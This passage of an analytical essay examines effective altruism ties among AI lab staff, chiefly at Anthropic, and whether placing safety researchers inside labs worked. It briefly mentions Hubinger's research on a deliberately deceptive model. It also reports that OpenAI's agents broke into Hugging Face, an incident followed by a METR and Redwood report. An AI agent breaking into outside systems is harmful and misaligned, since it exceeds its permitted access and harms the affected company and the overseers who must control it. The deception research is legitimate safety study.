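The causes people choose would be better evidence of a connection to the movement. Woo notes that the movement is particularly interested in causes that mainstream philanthropies overlook, so a large gift for shrimp welfare would suggest a connection more strongly than a gift to a local hospital. Takvim reports that some employees have invited charity representatives to the company's San Francisco offices to help plan their giving, and that animal welfare is a prominent subject, but doesn't say how many employees were involved. According to Longterm Wiki, matched shares go into donor-advised funds, from which donors can recommend grants later, so it may be years before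 anyone can see where the money went.

### Safety teams alone

None of the company-wide counts separates safety staff from everyone else. Of the signers named in the press, Hubinger is a safety researcher and Askell wrote the principles for how Claude should behave, but Tom Brown runs computing infrastructure, Jack Clark heads the Anthropic Institute and Avital Balwit is Amodei's chief of staff. Reporters tend to name senior people, so these examples don't show what jobs the other signers do.

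The share is probably higher on the safety teams, because many of the nonprofits and training programmes that prepare people for this work depend on funding from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. A safety researcher could easily have two ties to effective altruism without ever considering joining the movement, whereas a salesperson from another software company would be unlikely to have any.

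The share of safety and policy staff with ties to effective altruism can vary widely even if the company-wide share stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 250 of Anthropic's 5,000 staff (5 per cent) have a tie, and that 500 of the 5,000 work on safety or policy. If half of the 250 are on those teams, people with ties make up 25 per cent of the teams and less than 3 per cent of the rest of the company. If four-fifths are, the shares are 40 per cent and about 1 per cent.

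The only real numbers for safety and policy teams are old and cover few people. Of the 11 people known to have worked on safety or policy at OpenAI between 2016 and 2020, at least six (55 per cent) had a confirmed tie to effective altruism. But these 11 are the people reporters and podcasters noticed, and they were hired when the field was tiny. Today's teams also recruit experienced engineers and graduates of the labs' own fellowships, so a share above half would be surprising now, though not impossible.

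Surveys of the movement can't easily fill the gap. The EA Survey reaches people who already take part in effective altruism, so a question about employers would show what share of them work at labs. To find the share of lab staff who are effective altruists, we would also need to know what fraction of the effective altruists at each lab had answered. Forty respondents from Anthropic would imply a total of 80 effective altruists there if half had taken the survey, and 400 if only a tenth had.

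A survey of alignment researchers would come closer to answering this question, but it would mix lab staff with academics, independent researchers and people at nonprofits. If the organisers advertised it on LessWrong and the EA Forum, it would also reach effective altruists more easily than engineers who read neither site.

### Comparing labs and periods

The conference figures suggest that Anthropic has more people involved in the movement than its rivals do, in absolute numbers and probably as a share of staff. Assuming that the other four labs had 10,000 employees between them, their 14 registrants would be 0.14 per cent of staff, and Anthropic's rate would be seven to eleven times as high.

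Location explains part of the difference. A Google DeepMind researcher in London would have had to fly to San Francisco, while many Anthropic staff could have attended without travelling far. But OpenAI is also based in San Francisco, so distance can't explain why so few of its staff went. Several safety-focused employees had resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and effective altruists who still wanted to work at a lab may have preferred Anthropic after that.

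Changes over time are harder to measure because the evidence changes too. The pledge is the only tie we can track from OpenAI's early years to the present. OpenAI had about 55 staff in July 2017. Amodei had already signed, and Brown and Clark may have, so known signers made up between 2 and 5 per cent of the company. At Anthropic the figure could have been as high as 17 or 20 per cent in December 2023, and it had fallen to around 1 per cent by the end of 2026. The share of staff with connections most likely peaked in Anthropic's first years, when a group of friends, several of them signers, was hiring people it knew. It then fell steeply as the company grew, even if the number of connected people kept rising.

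Ties are also much more common near the top. Three of Anthropic's eight named founders (38 per cent) have signed the pledge, compared with about 1 per cent of all staff. The trust that chooses much of the board fits the same pattern, although it isn't part of the staff. In November 2025 The Information listed Zach Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, among its five trustees.

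The pattern may be similar at Google DeepMind, on a smaller scale. Few of its staff can have registered for the conference, but Rohin Shah and Allan Dafoe, who lead its work on AGI safety and frontier governance, both have ties to effective altruism.

### A study that could settle it

A researcher could answer much of this question without the labs' help. They could draw 400 names at random from each company's staff, using professional networking sites and the author lists of papers, and check each person against the public pledge list, published grants and their own CV. If 5 per cent of a company's sample had a tie, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 3 to 7 per cent, a large improvement on a guess of 2 to 10 per cent. The method would miss staff with no public profile and people who call themselves effective altruists only in private.

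The researcher would have to decide in advance what counts as an EA-funded organisation. Read literally, the term includes OpenAI, because Open Philanthropy gave it a grant, so everyone who worked there in the years the grant covered would have a tie. That would include all the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, whatever they thought of the movement. Stanford has also received Open Philanthropy money, and it would be absurd to count every Stanford graduate. A sensible rule would exclude the labs themselves and include a university employee only if EA money paid for their own post or research group.

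Self-identification requires asking people, and some would be reluctant to answer honestly. One remedy is to have each person toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer truthfully. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but if p is the true share, the expected share of yes answers is

0.5 + 0.5p

If 55 per cent say yes, the estimate for p is 10 per cent. The privacy makes this estimate less precise. With 2,500 replies, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, compared with just over 1 if everyone answered a direct question honestly.

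People interested in effective altruism would also be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. A researcher could check for this by comparing the share of respondents who say they have signed the pledge with the share of current staff who appear on the public list. If 4 per cent of respondents but only 1 per cent of staff had signed, signers would be heavily overrepresented, and the researcher could give their replies less weight. This correction would work only if people with other ties to effective altruism were about as likely to respond as signers were.

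The survey should ask about each of the four ties separately, along with the person's team, the year they joined and whether the tie came before the job. The order matters because someone who goes to their first conference after two years at Anthropic may have picked up the interest from colleagues. Running the same survey at a San Francisco technology company that doesn't train frontier models would show how much of the labs' share comes from hiring in that city.

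## Did placing people inside the labs do what was intended?

Effective altruists who recommended lab jobs hoped that recruits would do safety research, influence company decisions and warn the public if things went wrong. The recruits have done plenty of research, including some the labs probably would not have done without them. Evidence that they influenced big decisions is much harder to find. The public did receive warnings in 2026, but the most prominent came from a man who had just resigned from a job making models more capable.

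### More safety research

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until early 2026. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* quotes his farewell letter, which listed his successes. He had studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, and developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He had also put those defences into production, which nobody outside the company could have done.

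Someone else at Anthropic might have done Sharma's work. A company that sells AI to businesses has its own reasons to stop a model from flattering users, and stronger reasons to stop it from helping a terrorist. Anthropic would probably have funded both projects eventually, perhaps later or with worse results. Sharma also has no confirmed tie to effective altruism, so the movement can't simply claim his work as its own.

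Evan Hubinger's research is a better example. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that when Jared Kaplan warned that ordinary training might make Hubinger's deliberately deceptive model honest, Hubinger replied that such a result would be hard to interpret, because the team might not have tried hard enough to make the model deceptive. Few companies have a commercial reason to try that hard to make their own safety methods fail. But a nonprofit could have attempted something similar on a smaller, openly available model.

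A list of projects can't show how much a hire added, because the lab would usually have hired someone else and the recruit would have worked somewhere else. Suppose the recruit would produce a at the lab and b elsewhere, while the next-best candidate would produce c at the lab and d elsewhere. Hiring the recruit changes the total amount of safety research by

(a + d) − (b + c)

Suppose the recruit would do 10 units of useful safety research a year at the lab or 5 at a nonprofit, while the next candidate would do 8 at the lab or none in an advertising job. If the lab hires the recruit, the two produce 10 units in total. If it hires the next candidate, they produce 13, because the recruit does 5 at the nonprofit. Hiring the better researcher therefore reduces the total by 3. If the next candidate would do only 2 units at the lab, hiring the recruit would increase the total by 3.

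The strategy therefore works best when few other people could do the job, or when the company creates a post that would not otherwise exist. Hubinger's stress-testing team may meet both conditions. For many other posts the gain is probably smaller. Fabien Roger came to doubt how much Anthropic's resources had helped him, which suggests that a strong researcher can do nearly as much at a well-funded nonprofit.

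### Influence on company decisions

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He quit in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better. But in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits Anthropic with some decisions that required sacrifices, including letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next big pretraining run (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety.

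These decisions fit what the advocates of lab jobs wanted, but it is unclear who persuaded whom. Dario Amodei was worried about AI long before he employed anyone, and he might have made the same choices with a staff of ordinary engineers.

Anthropic has also removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, which Zarkesh attributes to competition. Holden Karnofsky, who once ran the movement's largest funder, helps write the rules that contained the commitment. He may have agreed with the change. Either way, having someone from the movement in that role did not guarantee the more cautious outcome.

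Zarkesh describes a longer drift in the same direction at Anthropic, which was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later saw progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He thinks altruism helped cause this, because employees who believe their company is more responsible than its rivals have a moral reason to keep it ahead and can justify compromises to do so. If he is right, safety-minded staff did have influence, but some of it sped up the company's AI development.

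When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei compared the pace of development to driving. He said the company had been doing 60 miles an hour and could now do 200, but "maybe let's only drive at 90 miles an hour". Even 90 is 50% faster than the old speed. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

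The same week that Sharma resigned, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the company's plans to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She had hoped to help OpenAI anticipate the problems AI would create, but concluded that it had "stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer" (Global News, *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*).

### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining

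Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team that studied when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that this might be the best way for him to help, and that the possibility was plausible enough to make the job worth trying.

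Carlsmith first considered an objection to the job itself. The worst dangers may come from models that ignore their instructions, and better instructions won't help much with those. He gave this some weight, but thought a model could also cause a catastrophe while doing what it was told, as King Midas got exactly what he wished for. He thought the document might also affect other risks, such as someone using AI to seize power. He also considered himself especially well suited to the work. This affects how much difference it made that he took the job, because few other candidates had spent years writing philosophy about dangerous AI.

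Carlsmith believed that Anthropic did good on balance, because a frontier lab can set an example for the industry and share credible evidence of danger. But he was less sure of this than he would have liked, since the company might do more harm than good by speeding up the AI race. He also didn't think Anthropic's overall effect settled whether he should work there, since one person can do good inside a harmful organisation.

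Some people think that anyone worried about AI should focus on slowing or stopping its development, preferably from outside the companies. Carlsmith agreed that restraint was extremely important, but argued that a pause mainly gives people time to learn how to make AI safe, which somebody still has to do. He added that staff can also press for restraint from inside a lab.

He had less to say against the complaint that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's talent. He called it a real concern and accepted that he was adding to it. He also admitted that his new colleagues, salary and shares might distort his judgement, and planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving or seeing the shares lose value.

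Carlsmith had made sure in advance that Anthropic would need to approve only what he wrote about his work there. He could write freely about everything else as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If he found in practice that he could not, he would treat that as a strong reason to resign.

He put the chance that this technology would destroy humanity's future at 10 per cent or more. He thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any of the companies to build it yet. He also thought that Anthropic might at some point have reason to drop out of the race and should then do so, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

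### Helping the race, and making it respectable

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI, called Carlsmith a sellout. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*.

Liron Shapira, her interviewer, accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere, but thinks their sincerity makes the problem worse, because if people who fear AI are building it, everyone else can feel that building it is acceptable (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Carlsmith tried to prevent this by publishing his disagreements with the company. But the recording of his essay lasts 32 minutes, and far more people will learn that a respected safety thinker joined Anthropic than will hear his reservations.

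Safety researchers also directly helped to build the models. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Amodei wanted language models good enough to discuss human values with people. He argued that the company should scale them up as fast as possible but not release them immediately. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, took a memo in favour of larger language models with him to DeepMind in 2019. Training on human feedback began as safety research and later made chatbots easier to sell. Some graduates of safety training programmes have gone into capabilities work.

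Defenders usually argue that other people would have built these systems anyway. This has some merit, since a team at Google invented the underlying design and many of OpenAI's researchers had no connection with the movement. But other people might have built the systems a few years later, and anyone who wanted more time for safety research should have valued that delay.

If we excuse a recruit's work on GPT-3 on the defence that someone else would have done it, we should also reduce the credit for a recruit's safety research for the same reason. Critics often make the opposite mistake by blaming the recruits for everything the labs built while assuming that the safety work would have happened without them.

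The critics' case is strongest against the founding of Anthropic. Someone who joined a safety team at OpenAI or DeepMind could reasonably hope to improve a company that would have existed anyway, but Anthropic would not have existed without its safety-minded founders. Zarkesh thinks it has significantly accelerated the AI race by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese companies a better model to copy, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google.

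Carlsmith's best reply is that the industry would be worse without Anthropic. The video-maker Robert Miles told Shapira that Anthropic was well placed to deal with the problem, but that it would be better if nobody were building superintelligence. Both views can be true. Whether Anthropic helps overall depends on how much its example restrains the other labs compared with how much its competition drives them on, and nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic to make that comparison.

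### Who left, and who stayed

The table lists the departures that bear most on the strategy.

| Person | Left | Work there | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Led alignment research | Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Safety | AI forecasting |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, early 2026 | Led safeguards research | Hoped to study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, early 2026 | Research | Explained her reasons in the *New York Times* |
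| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | Safety | METR |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic, about August 2026 | Capabilities and infrastructure | Wrote to his former colleagues |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining | Campaigning for a slowdown |
| Robert O'Callahan | Google, autumn 2026 | AI chips | – |

The departures from OpenAI in 2024 were a clear setback for the hope that safety staff could influence the labs from inside. Leike had a senior post, a large project and a public promise of computing power, and still thought he should leave. However, he moved straight to Anthropic, so although he had lost faith in OpenAI, he evidently still believed in working at the labs.

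Moves like his help one lab but weaken another. Anthropic gained an experienced research leader, and OpenAI lost one of the people most likely to object to a risky decision. If worried staff keep leaving whichever company seems least careful, that company will become even less careful.

Most of Anthropic's safety staff have stayed. Zarkesh writes that few people leave, which agrees with the low attrition the company reported. Those who stay may trust the company, think they can do more good inside it, or want to keep their shares. Zarkesh recognised how much he had been rationalising his own work only after he left and had hundreds of conversations with people outside.

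We can't learn much from the silence of those who remain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that current employees speak less about extinction than former ones because their colleagues discourage it and because they sometimes lack permission, especially at Anthropic. Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic was more generous, but he was a well-known writer who negotiated it before he started.

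Employees have spoken out together at least once without resigning. In July 2026, about 1,300 staff from American frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Anthropic probably has no more than about 500 staff with any tie to effective altruism, and its rivals seem to have fewer, so many of the signatories must have come to the same view without such a tie.

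### Did the alarm work?

Sharma's resignation had little visible effect. He warned that the "world is in peril" from several connected crises and said he had seen how hard it was for people at Anthropic and elsewhere to act on their values. A politician would have struggled to find anything specific to respond to in what he wrote. Gizmodo mocked him for being vague. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* supplied its own examples, such as accepting money from authoritarian regimes.

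On 7 September 2026 Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic and said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought that staff at OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, had not taken in what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were caught in a race (Fortune, 2026).

Five days later, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed it within hours. Nate Soares of MIRI went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six members of Congress came to ask him questions.

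Coxon deserves only part of the credit. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, only two months earlier, and the open letter had followed. Amodei may already have been planning his essay. Still, researchers had been giving similar warnings for years without getting this response.

Coxon's warning probably doesn't show that the strategy of placing people in labs worked, because nobody seems to have placed him. He had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and mixed with rationalists in London, but he has no confirmed tie to effective altruism. He joined OpenAI through a residency for researchers new to AI. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a friend once tried to persuade him to stop working on pretraining because it was dangerous, but he carried on. O'Callahan and Zarkesh weren't safety researchers either.

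The movement may have contributed more from outside the labs. Coxon noticed when members of OpenAI's safety team left, and he asked people in AI safety for advice after deciding to resign. Researchers at nonprofits then spread his message. People listened to him because he had worked at both companies, but an ordinary engineer with doubts could give the same kind of testimony.

Coxon's resignation shows that an insider can warn people effectively, but also that it is difficult to do so from inside. He had spent three years helping to build the systems he warned about. If employees must resign before they can speak freely, the lab loses a worried employee with each warning.

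### A coordinated campaign?

Critics of the movement suspect that warnings about AI serve the labs' commercial interests. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Jack Clark of frightening people as part of a strategy of "regulatory capture", in which a company gets rules written in its own favour. Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei sincerely believed their warnings. Mowshowitz adds that companies trying to spread fear for profit would hardly discourage their staff from talking about the risks. But sincere people can also favour rules that suit them, and Zarkesh expects every lab's views on regulation to reflect its competitive interests to some degree.

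The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the broader accusation in 2026 that effective altruists had used the Hugging Face attack, the open letter and Coxon's resignation in a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government slowdown. The table separates the facts the newspaper reports from the conclusions it draws.

| Event | Reported facts | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July | The nonprofits Guidelight and Encode helped to organise it. Guidelight's Page Hedley spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. | The movement was using the letter to gain power |
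| Report on the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood, August | METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, started a student effective altruism group. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood. | The report prepared the ground for later events |
| Coxon's resignation, September | The Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before his post. Encode's Nathan Calvin and Kokotajlo reposted it within 15 minutes. | The network had planned a media campaign |
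| Amodei's essay, September | It appeared five days after Coxon's post. | The earlier events had all led up to it |

Many of the personal ties are real. Hedley's username on the EA Forum is mhpage, and he used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, so he is probably the Michael Page on its early policy team. Other items on the newspaper's list mean very little. The list repeatedly counts an EA Forum account as a connection, though anyone can open one, and it includes a past romantic relationship.

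In such a small field, an investigator would find shared funders and old friendships whether or not anyone was coordinating. Suppose the initial chance of a coordinated campaign is 20 per cent. If these ties would certainly appear with a campaign and 95 per cent of the time without one, finding them raises that chance to only about 21 per cent.

The timing of Coxon's announcement is better evidence of coordination. The Journal's interview with him appeared 18 minutes before his resignation, so they must have arranged the timing, and some of the people who reposted him so quickly probably knew it was coming. But anyone with a big announcement might coordinate like this, and it doesn't show that the same people planned the open letter, METR's investigation or Amodei's essay.

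The supposed allies also disagree sharply. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading. These actions don't seem intended to help Anthropic, which the Stanford Review presents as part of the network, although people can cooperate on one campaign and disagree over another.

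The newspaper printed no reply from anyone it named. Coxon has said elsewhere that he made the decision alone, sought advice only afterwards and was surprised by the response. Fortune (2026) reported that he also denied his warning was a "marketing stunt".

Leaders of effective altruism organisations have responded to similar charges from Sacks and the White House. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them". Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if that meant its story sometimes went untold. But Robinson is also one of Anthropic's trustees, which shows that a movement without a leader can still have people in influential positions.
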